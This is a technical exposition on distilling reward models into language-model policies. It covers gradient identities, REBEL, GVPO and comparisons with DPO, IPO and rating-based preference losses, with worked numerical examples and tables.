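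The factor $4\beta$ affects only the size of the steps. At $\beta=0.1$, plain gradient descent on the loss moves 0.4 times as far as gradient ascent on $J$ with the same learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which removes most of the factor's effect.

The identity predates its use on language models. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved it in *VarGrad* for variational inference, where the task is to approximate a posterior distribution. Their loss is half the variance of the log-ratio between the approximation and the posterior, and its gradient equals that of the KL divergence. Taking $\pi^*$ as the posterior gives the identity used here. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the RLHF version in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. Their loss is half the variance, which is a quarter of the pair loss, so their factor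 is $-\beta$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the penalty half of the identity separately. It shows that half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its derivative, averaged over on-policy samples, is exactly the divergence's gradient.

### Why the sampling distribution has to stay fixed

Richter and colleagues warn that the identity fails if one sets $\mu=\pi_\theta$ before differentiating, because changing $\theta$ then also changes which pairs the loss averages over. Tang and colleagues derive the extra gradient term, which lowers the probability of responses with large squared residuals. They prove that both versions have $\pi^*$ as their only minimiser among policies with the same support as the reference policy, although training follows a different path in each.

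With a limited network, the two versions can also end in different places. In the tied-response example the on-policy loss, as a function of $\theta$, is

$$2p(1-p)(\theta-1.5)^2+\tfrac12(1-p).$$

As $\theta$ grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero. The policy then always gives the first response, which yields $J=0.90$, lower than the untrained reference policy's 1.0. The loss falls because the policy no longer produces the responses it fits badly. Standard software avoids this because automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed data.

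For the same reason, the value of an on-policy loss is a poor measure of progress. Any policy that always gives the same response has zero loss on its own pairs, and its gradient is also zero, as in ordinary policy-gradient training. Sampling from the policy matches the weights of RLHF but doesn't solve exploration. A good response that the policy gives once in a million tries contributes almost nothing until the policy samples it, whereas an offline dataset can contain that response from the start.

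### Groups of responses and RLOO

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each sampled response's reward by that response's score function. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) first subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. This reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average.

With $K$ sampled responses, the distillation loss gives this estimator exactly, for every batch and not just on average. Write $e_k$ for the residual of response $k$. Averaging the squared differences over all pairs and differentiating gives

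$$-4\beta\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(e_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}e_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x).$$

The part after $-4\beta$ is the RLOO estimator, with the KL penalty subtracted from each reward. Sun and colleagues prove that their leave-one-out squared loss is equivalent to RLOO at reward scale $\eta=1$, up to a constant that depends on $K$. At other values of $\eta$, their loss gives RLOO with every reward multiplied by $\eta$.

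The link to policy gradients depends on the squared distance. Sun and colleagues show that the softmax distance replaces the reward in the REINFORCE formula with a difference between two softmax probabilities, one from the implicit rewards and one from the explicit rewards, so the result is no longer the gradient of $J$. In the tied-response example with on-policy pairs, the Bernoulli distance settles where $\sigma(\theta)$ is the average of $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(2)$, at $\theta=1.42$ instead of 1.5.

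The equivalence also holds only for the first gradient step after sampling. That step changes the policy, so the samples are slightly out of date for any further steps on the same responses, and the two methods' updates then differ.

### REBEL: a new regression in every round

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn this into an algorithm that solves a series of regressions. Each round has four steps:

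1. For each prompt, draw a response $y$ from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another, $y'$, from a base distribution $\mu$. The base can be $\pi_t$ itself or a fixed dataset.
2. Score both responses.
3. Fit the policy to the reward difference, with $\pi_t$ in place of the reference policy:

$$\min_\theta\sum\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}-r(x,y)+r(x,y')\Big)^2.$$

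4. Take the fitted policy as $\pi_{t+1}$ and start again.

Gao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$ and call $\eta$ a learning rate. In most of their experiments both responses come from $\pi_t$. If the second comes from a dataset, only part of the gradient is a policy gradient. At the start of a round, when $y$ is still on-policy, the loss gradient is

$$-2\beta\,\nabla J-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[(e(x,y')-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e])\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big],$$

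where $J$ now has $\pi_t$ as its reference. The second term raises the probability of dataset responses that have larger residuals than the policy's average output, and lowers that of the others.

How the algorithm relates to older methods depends on how thoroughly it solves each regression. An exact solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits each step by a divergence suited to the problem, here the KL divergence. The policy's expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and its gap to the best policy shrinks at a rate of $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. The gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible responses, which is about 260 for the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues.

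A cheaper solution uses a straight-line approximation. Near $\theta_t$, the log-ratio is roughly $\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)^\top(\theta-\theta_t)$, which turns step 3 into ordinary least squares. Solving that problem once is a Gauss–Newton step. With both responses from $\pi_t$, the solution is

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\frac1\beta\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}^{\top}\big].$$

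Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small parameter change alters the policy's output distribution, and $F^\dagger$ is its pseudo-inverse. The formula is the natural policy gradient, a method from 2001 that takes larger steps in directions where the output distribution barely changes. Gao and colleagues prove the more general version for a mixture of $\pi_t$ and $\mu$. If every response has its own logit, the linear approximation is exact for differences, and the natural gradient step is the same as mirror descent.

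For a language model, $F$ would have a row and a column for each of the model's billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues therefore avoid computing $F$. They run an ordinary optimiser on the squared loss, and their updates lie between a plain gradient step and the exact solution.

### What REBEL guarantees

An exact fit on all possible responses is too much to ask of supervised learning. The main theorem of Gao and colleagues requires only that in every round the average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$, on new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between a comparison policy's probability and $\mu$'s probability for any response. With a suitable step size, at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds has an expected reward within

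$$O\Big(\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\Big)$$

of the comparison policy's. The first term is the cost of stopping after $T$ rounds, and the second is the cost of fitting the rewards on one distribution and relying on them under another.

The offline bound in the last section had $C$ outside the square root and required the data to cover the trained policy as well as the optimum. In REBEL, one response of each pair comes from $\pi_t$, so the data automatically cover the current policy, and only coverage of the comparison policy depends on $\mu$. The error may still have to be very small. If $C$ is a million, $\varepsilon$ must be $10^{-8}$ to bring the second term down to 0.1, before constants. The guarantee also concerns expected reward under the given reward function, without a KL penalty, so it doesn't ensure that the policy stays close to the original model.

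If $y$ comes from some other distribution, the bound gains another factor, the largest ratio of $\pi_t$'s probability to that distribution's. Gao and colleagues used another distribution in one set of experiments, sampling five responses per prompt and training on the best and the worst. This widens the reward gap and gives $\mu$ better responses. They say that the worst of five still covers $\pi_t$, but the coverage is thin. A response at the 90th percentile of reward is about 2,000 times rarer among worst-of-five picks than in the policy's own output.

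### Moving the reference changes the objective

REBEL penalises distance from the last policy, not from the supervised fine-tuned model. If every round reaches its exact solution, the factors multiply, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *GVPO++* that this is the RLHF optimum for the original reference policy with penalty strength $\beta/k$. So $k$ rounds at $\beta$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta/k$, and the process no longer solves the original problem. At $\beta=1$, the three-response example passes through the same policies as under DDO-RM. The table adds their rewards, divergences and values of $J$.

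| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the original policy | $J$ at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.92 | 1.29 | 0.63 |

The reward keeps rising, but by the third round the original objective is lower than before training. A larger $\beta$ makes the change in each round smaller but does not stop the drift.

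At the start of each round, the policy equals its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the first gradient is that of the expected reward alone. The KL penalty acts only from the second step on. A program that resets the reference after every gradient step therefore applies no KL penalty, whatever $\beta$ is.

To keep the original objective and still move in small steps, one can charge for both distances, with strength $\beta$ for the original reference and $\lambda$ for the last policy. By the formula for several reference policies in the section on the equivalence proof, each round then has the solution

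$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_0^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\,\pi_t^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}\,e^{r/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

Repeated rounds converge to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, up to normalisation. With $\beta=\lambda=1$, the probability of C in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.353, then 0.441, then 0.486, and approaches 0.529.

### Reference resets in practice

The equality between $k$ rounds at $\beta$ and one round at $\beta/k$ assumes that every round converges. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this equality on summarising Reddit posts. They trained with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which, like RLOO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. A strong "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and a weaker one trained on its choices supplied the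 training rewards.

One run used $\beta=0.06$ with a fixed reference. Another used $\beta=0.3$ and reset the reference every 200 steps, so that its effective penalty would reach 0.06 after five rounds. At 1,200 steps the two runs had similar training rewards, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. No fixed $\beta$ matched it. Lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ with the original reference helped, but did not match it either.

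For a policy with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. But for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share fell slightly, from 82.5% without resets to 82.0% with them. In instruction-following experiments with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, resets were slightly better than a fixed penalty for a 0.5-billion-parameter model (17.4% against 16.9%) and worse for a 3-billion-parameter one (49.2% against 52.8%).

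Ackermann and colleagues think that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in its parameters barely change the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. Within each round, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error all fell after the training reward had levelled off. Their proof of the link between flatness and accuracy assumes that actions are continuous and the true reward is smooth, which is not the case for text, so the explanation rests mainly on these correlations. The result does show that methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce different models after a finite run. Each round used policy gradients, and it remains open whether using regression instead would bring the same benefit.

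### Learning from older responses

Generating text is slow, so it helps to take several training steps on each batch or to let the copy of the model that generates text lag behind the one being trained. Policy-gradient methods then need to multiply each response's contribution by an importance weight, the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. If each token in a 500-token response has become 1% more likely, the weight is already about 145. Clipping the weights, as in PPO, keeps training stable but biases the gradient.

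Without importance weights, a policy gradient computed on samples from the reference policy can converge to the wrong policy. In a small tabular problem with only such samples, Tang and colleagues compared an unweighted policy gradient with an exact KL penalty to their regression, AGRO. Only AGRO converged to $\pi^*$. The three-response example shows why. With samples from the reference policy, the reward term pushes A's logit down by 0.35 at every step, however rare A has become, while the penalty's opposing push weakens as A's probability shrinks. The policy ends near (0, 0.52, 0.48), where $J$ is about 0.78 instead of 1.03. The regression avoids this because the squared log-ratio of each sampled response grows until it balances the reward.

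Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *GVPO*. GVPO (group variance policy optimization) uses the variance form of the distillation loss, and its theorem is the equivalence theorem for groups. The theorem requires only that the sampling distribution cover every response the reference policy can give. The sampling probabilities can be unknown, so the responses can be old ones or come from people. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also interpret the theorem as a guarantee of convergence, which does not follow for a neural network. In the 2026 version, they more cautiously describe a well-defined target.

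Written out for $\beta=1$, the GVPO loss has three parts, up to terms without $\theta$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\log\pi_\theta)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi_\theta,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-2\operatorname{Cov}(r,\log\pi_\theta).$$

Zhang and colleagues removed the variance and the covariance with the reference one at a time, and both times the model produced incoherent text and scored zero on all five mathematics benchmarks. Both failures follow from the algebra. Without the variance, the loss has no lower bound, and the covariance with the reference pushes the model to make likely responses ever more likely. Without that covariance, the optimum is proportional to $e^{r}$ alone, as if the reference policy were uniform over all token sequences. With both removed, leaving only the reward part, training went well at first but diverged after about a tenth of the run.

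In the main experiments the reference was the policy at the start of each step, as in REBEL, so the penalty again weakens as the number of steps grows. Each step sampled responses to 1,024 prompts and used them in four updates of 256 prompts each, so only the first update was exactly on-policy. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0% on the five benchmarks, compared with 46.7% with GRPO. Ten repeated runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model showed smaller gains of 0.6 to 2.0 points per benchmark, with standard deviations between runs of 0.7 to 2.2 points. In a separate test with eight responses per prompt, replacing some new responses with older ones made little difference to accuracy on one benchmark, which supports the claim that the method tolerates old data.

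*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) builds the lag into the objective. In its method, OAPL, the reference is the copy of the model that generates the text, which may be well behind the copy in training. The samples therefore come from the reference policy, and old responses need no correction. OAPL has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Each time the generating copy receives new weights, the reference changes too. If training reaches the target between updates, $n$ updates again amount to a single round at $\beta/n$.

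## Scores or labels: comparison with direct preference optimization

Distillation can use new pairs of responses drawn during training because a reward model can score any response. It trains on the difference between the two scores in each pair, whereas DPO trains only on labels for pairs that people have already compared.

### The best fit to a single label

For a labelled pair, let $d=\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)$ be the gap in implicit reward between the winner and the loser. DPO's loss on the pair is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which falls from 0.69 at $d=0$ to 0.049 at $d=3$ and keeps falling as $d$ grows. If people compare the same two responses many times and the first wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the first response's implicit reward exceeds the second's by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.10 if it wins three times out of four. With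 only one label, the winner's share is 100%, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

Fisch and colleagues consider a whole dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and assume that each response has its own parameter. They prove that every global minimiser of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, whatever the value of $\beta$ (Proposition 1). A policy is a global minimiser exactly when it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response some positive probability, however small (Corollary 1). Suppose B is preferred to A in the data, and C never appears. A policy that answers B 80% of the time and C the rest is a minimiser, and so is one that answers C 99.9999% of the time and B the rest.

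A larger $\beta$ slows the movement towards such a policy but does not prevent it. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 5 means that training has multiplied the winner's probability relative to the loser's by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. In a real run, the gap stays finite because the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. The number of training steps determines its size, but nothing in the data indicates when to stop. Fisch and colleagues think their assumptions are more realistic than they look, since preference datasets usually have one or a few labels per prompt and the policies have billions of parameters.

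In a real network, responses share parameters, which can make matters worse. Fisch and colleagues study a bag-of-words model, which draws every token independently from the same distribution. Suppose three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equally likely at first, and people prefer "a b" to "a c". Gradient descent raises the logit of $b$ by some amount $\tau$, lowers that of $c$ by the same amount and leaves that of $a$ unchanged. As $\tau$ grows, the probability of "a b" rises from 0.11 to 0.16 and then falls. At $\tau=3$ it is 0.045, while "b b", which appears in no comparison, has probability 0.90. They prove that, in general, probability moves from the preferred response to one that only repeats the token that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one.

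### What a finite target prevents

Distillation has a finite target for every pair, so training stops changing the policy once the policy reaches it. If the reward gap between "a b" and "a c" is 1 and $\beta=1$, training ends at $\tau=0.5$, where "a b" has probability 0.156 and the losing response also keeps some probability.

However, the target is finite in units of reward, and the policy's log-probabilities have to change by the reward gap divided by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the same reward gap takes the model to $\tau=5$, where "a b" has a probability of 0.007 and "b b" has 0.987. A finite target also fixes only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in a pair, so a policy can match the reward difference between A and B exactly and still answer C 99% of the time, as shown in the section on the proof.

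More pairs help in such cases, and distillation can add them without new human labels. The reward model can score "b b", and if the score is low, training on a pair that includes it lowers its probability. Once the pairs link all the responses, they also determine the distilled policy completely, whereas DPO's targets stay infinite. With one label for B over A and one for C over B, DPO's optimal policy always answers C, while the optimal distilled policy is the same as RLHF's.

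### IPO and other fixed targets

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO in a family of losses, each a convex function of the same gap $d$. The family includes IPO, which sets a constant target for the gap, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss and stops increasing the gap once it reaches a threshold.

| Method | Data for a pair | Best gap in implicit reward |
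|---|---|---|
| DPO | One label | Infinite |
| DPO | Many labels, share $p$ for the winner | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| SLiC | One label | Anything from 1 upwards |
| IPO | One label | ½ |
| Distillation | Two scores | The difference between them |

IPO's constant depends on the convention. The value ½ comes from writing the loss as $(d-\tfrac12)^2$, and other papers use 1 and rescale $\beta$.

IPO's constant target avoids infinite gaps but treats a narrow win like an overwhelming one. With many labels on many pairs, IPO recovers some of the lost information about margins, because a response that usually wins gets pulled up more often than down. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$, the reward that minimises the squared loss is, up to a constant, the probability of beating a random response from $\mu$. IPO's ideal policy is thus the RLHF optimum with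 this win rate as the reward. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can raise one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Win rates also depend on $\mu$, so adding weak responses to it changes every response's reward. DPO's optimum does not depend on which responses are compared, provided it has unlimited labels from a Bradley–Terry model and the policy can fit every gap.

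### Where the finite gap comes from

The reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, and its loss is the same function of a reward gap. If it could fit every label perfectly, its reward gaps would also be infinite, and distillation would copy them. The targets are finite because the reward model is a real network trained for a finite time, and their quality depends on how well it generalises. Because distillation trains the reward model separately, developers can regularise it, test it on held-out comparisons and pick the best version before they train the policy.

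Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, state the objection to using a reward model at all. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model trained on a set of labels therefore holds no more information about people's preferences than the labels do. They also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution for any dataset if the reward models and the implicit rewards of the policies form the same set of functions, training is exact, and the policy class contains the unrestricted optimum. The result also holds for distillation when its pairs link all the responses, since the policy can match the reward model exactly.

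Yet methods that use a reward model and fresh samples usually beat purely offline ones. Swamy and colleagues studied why in experiments on summarisation. The explanation with the most support is a gap between generation and verification, meaning that for many tasks it is simpler to recognise a good answer than to produce one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from few labels, and the second stage has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. The experiments gave evidence against several other explanations, including better regularisation and a computational benefit from on-policy samples. Distillation has the same first stage, and its second stage narrows the search in the same way to the extent that the scored pairs cover the responses that matter.

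### When the policy cannot express the reward

With unlimited labels, DPO is itself a form of distillation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, measured by the Bernoulli distance that RPO also uses, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If some policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward, DPO finds that policy. Otherwise the model is misspecified, and the result depends on the mix of pairs.

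Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a uniform reference policy. The network has one parameter, $\theta$, and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best response. If most of the data compare the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ to favor the first over the third. They prove that for large $\beta$ the resulting policy ranks the first response above the second and has a lower expected reward than the reference policy. This happens even though the labels are clean and the reference policy gives all three responses equally often.

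Knowing the exact scores doesn't help. The table shows the example for $\beta=1$ when 90% of the pairs compare the first and third responses and the other two kinds of pair make up 5% each.

| Method | $\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, unlimited labels | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Distillation, true scores | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
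| Distillation, all pairs equally often | −0.5 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Best policy in the class for RLHF | −1.0 | 0.66 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

DPO and distillation both fail because they fit the same restricted set of implicit rewards to the same lopsided pairs. Distillation can avoid this failure by scoring pairs drawn from the current policy. By the identity in the last section, it then follows the gradient of $J$ and reaches the result in the last row. Gopalan and colleagues propose a different fix, AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss so that the parameters need not account for the part of the reward they cannot express.

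In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited data and exact training. They ask whether the reward-model class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the optimal RLHF policy for that reward, and they evaluate the final policies by $J$ under the true reward. The last column below follows from the earlier results on distillation.

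| What is too limited | RLHF and DPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither class | Equal | Equal, if the pairs link all responses |
| Only the policy class | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the pairs; on-policy pairs give the RLHF gradient |
| Only the reward class | DPO at least as good | Copies the reward model's error, as RLHF does |
| Both, with identical reward functions | Equal | Equal, if the pairs link all responses |
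| Both, with different reward functions | Either can win | Either can win |

In the second row's setting, DPO can do worse than RLHF even when it samples on-policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case where this happens with a sampler designed to bring online DPO's gradient close to that of $J$. When the reward and policy classes are both too limited and express the same functions, online DPO can beat RLHF, because it keeps collecting labels on the current policy's responses. RLHF with a fixed reward model collects no new labels, and neither does distillation from that model.

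The third row gives the main theoretical argument against distillation. If the reward model is too small or too badly trained to represent what people want, a capable policy learns more from the raw labels than from the reward model's scores. Shi and colleagues tested limits on the policy and on the reward model in experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO beat RLHF.

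### How many labels each method needs

Labels are limited in practice, which favours the separate reward model. A reward model has to score only finished responses, but a policy has to assign probabilities token by token. For the policy to be optimal, its first tokens must already reflect the rewards of everything that may follow, as in the two-token example from the section on the loss. Shi and colleagues write the quantity that the policy must learn as

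$$q^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{q^*(y_{t+1}\mid y_{\le t})/\beta}\Big],$$

with $q^*$ equal to the reward at the last token. This mixes the reward with the reference policy's habits, so a simple reward can require a complicated $q^*$.

They prove that DPO can have a larger error than a reward model on a constructed task with two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model restricted to at most $k$ features has a mean squared error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the first-token values it must learn depend on all the features. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, the ratio of these rates is about 14, ignoring constants. However, the proof of this advantage relies on finding the best $k$ features exactly, which is computationally hard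 in general. They also analyse a practical estimator, but its error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is below $d/n$ only when $n$ is smaller than about $d^2/(k\log d)$. The lower bound for DPO requires $n$ of at least about $d^2$, so the results don't establish an advantage for the practical estimator.

Experiments also suggest that DPO learns the reward less well than a separate reward model does. Shi and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 model both as a reward model and with DPO on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The fewer comparisons they used, the larger the reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward in predicting preferences. Fisch and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lin and colleagues that separately trained reward models are more accurate and generalise better than the implicit reward of a DPO model. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Razin and colleagues (2026) on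 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO again learned the reward less well.

A distilled policy also has an implicit reward and must learn the same complicated $q^*$, but it learns from scores instead of directly from human labels. The expensive labels train only the simpler reward model, and the policy can then learn from as many scored pairs as the available computation allows. The method therefore needs fewer labels, but more computation and pairs with good coverage.

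### Using ratings and labels together

Some datasets contain both labels and ratings. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, develop losses for this case. Let $t$ be the difference between the winner's and the loser's ratings. Their first method, RDPO, adds the rating to the unknown reward in the RLHF objective and repeats the derivation of DPO, which gives

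$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(d-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}t\Big).$$

The smaller $\beta_1$ is, the more weight the rating has. Subtracting a finite number only shifts the DPO loss sideways, so with a single label the optimal gap is still infinite. The rating determines how large the gap must be before the gradient becomes small.

The second method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating difference as the true reward difference plus Gaussian noise of variance $V$, independent of the label. Maximum likelihood then leads to the sum of the DPO loss and the distillation loss:

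$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(d)+\frac{(t-d)^2}{2V}.$$

This loss has a finite optimum even with one label. With $t=1$, the best gap is 1.23 when $V=1$ and 2.10 when the rating is much less reliable, at $V=10$. The two terms can use different pairs, so a developer can combine a small labelled dataset with a large scored one.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove an exponential factor from the error bound. With labels alone, the bound on DPO's shortfall in $J$ contains the factor $R e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For $R=5$, the exponential part is about 22,000. The factor reflects how poorly labels measure large reward gaps, as the section on limited data described. If the true gap is 5, the worse response wins only about one comparison in 150, so a few dozen labels will probably all agree. Ratings can measure the gap directly. The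 theorem for RDPO requires a policy class that contains the RLHF optimum for every bounded reward, and a restricted search within that class. It allows some error in the ratings, measured by how far the differences between ratings are from the true reward differences on typical pairs.

The gain depends on where the ratings come from. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, GPT-4 supplied them, so they contain information that the labels don't. Scores from a reward model trained on the same labels add no information, and the reward model's error bound has the same exponential dependence on the reward range. Viano and colleagues point out that a label doesn't show whether both responses were good or both bad, and the difference between two ratings doesn't show this either.

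### Does the equivalence depend on the ranking?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a stronger claim about DPO. They argue that its derivation conceals an assumption, namely that the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Taking logarithms of the optimum gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

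If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the first term on the right can outweigh the second, and the RLHF optimum still favours that response. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this happens for no pair in the data.

The formula is correct, but the theorem does not follow from it. DPO's derivation replaces a reward difference with a difference of log-ratios, and the two are equal whichever response is more likely. Yang and colleagues concede this in one appendix, and in another they concede that RLHF's own optimum can make the worse response more likely. To show what does matter, the table gives the probability of the better response for a prompt with two responses, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=1$.

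| Reference policy | Condition of Yang and colleagues | RLHF optimum | DPO, unlimited labels | DPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Holds | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Fails | 0.232 | 0.232 | 1 |

The two methods agree in both rows when labels are unlimited and disagree in both when there is only one label. The proof of the theorem switches between these cases. It uses the full label probabilities to show that the condition is sufficient. To show that the condition is necessary, it uses a loss that contains only the winner's label, and finds a policy with a larger gap and a lower loss. But such a policy exists whether or not the condition holds, so this half of the proof establishes only the infinite target that Fisch and colleagues had already described, which does not depend on the reference policy's ranking.

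The paper does raise a separate question, whether the shared optimum is a good one. In the second row of the table, RLHF, distillation and DPO with unlimited labels all leave the better response at 23%, because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference. Making the better response the more likely one requires a smaller $\beta$, a better reference policy or a different objective, since switching from labels to scores doesn't change the optimum.

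Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. This percentage is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems, because a longer response is usually less likely, however good it is. In their data, the reference policy's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 47, while the reward term averages only 0.2. The reference policy therefore almost entirely determines the sign of the total, which probably depends largely on length and wording.

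Their argument about weak gradients is better founded. The size of DPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-d)$, which depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not on which response is now more likely. Suppose the reference policy's log-ratio is −50 and $\beta=0.1$. Training must raise $d$ to 5 before the preferred response becomes as likely as the rejected one, and by then $\sigma(-d)$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. With a spread of 47, such pairs are common. A finite run can therefore lower the loss steadily and still leave many preferred responses less likely than the rejected ones, although DPO's optimum for a single label would reverse them all. Distillation's gradient does not fade this way before reaching its target, but the target itself may leave the preferred response less likely. With a reward gap of 1, distillation moves the log-ratio from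 −50 to −40 and stops there.

To go past this point, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts from $d$ in the DPO loss a margin proportional to $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. For texts of 100 tokens with an average probability of one half, this margin would be about $10^{30}$, so a working implementation has to rescale it. They tested the method on reference policies that they had deliberately trained on rejected responses. With these policies, DPO won 15–17% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark after a correction for length, and CPO won 24–28%. CPO is no longer designed to reach the RLHF optimum, so the result is evidence for changing the objective when the reference policy is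 bad.

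## Distilling from several uncertain reward models

A policy distilled from a reward model also learns its mistakes, which can vary a lot between reward models that look equally good. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each task. These had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models that started from different pretraining runs usually disagreed about which of 16 responses was best. Fisch and colleagues therefore extend distillation to a set $\mathcal S$ of plausible reward models and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them.

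### The worst-case objective

Their pessimistic objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

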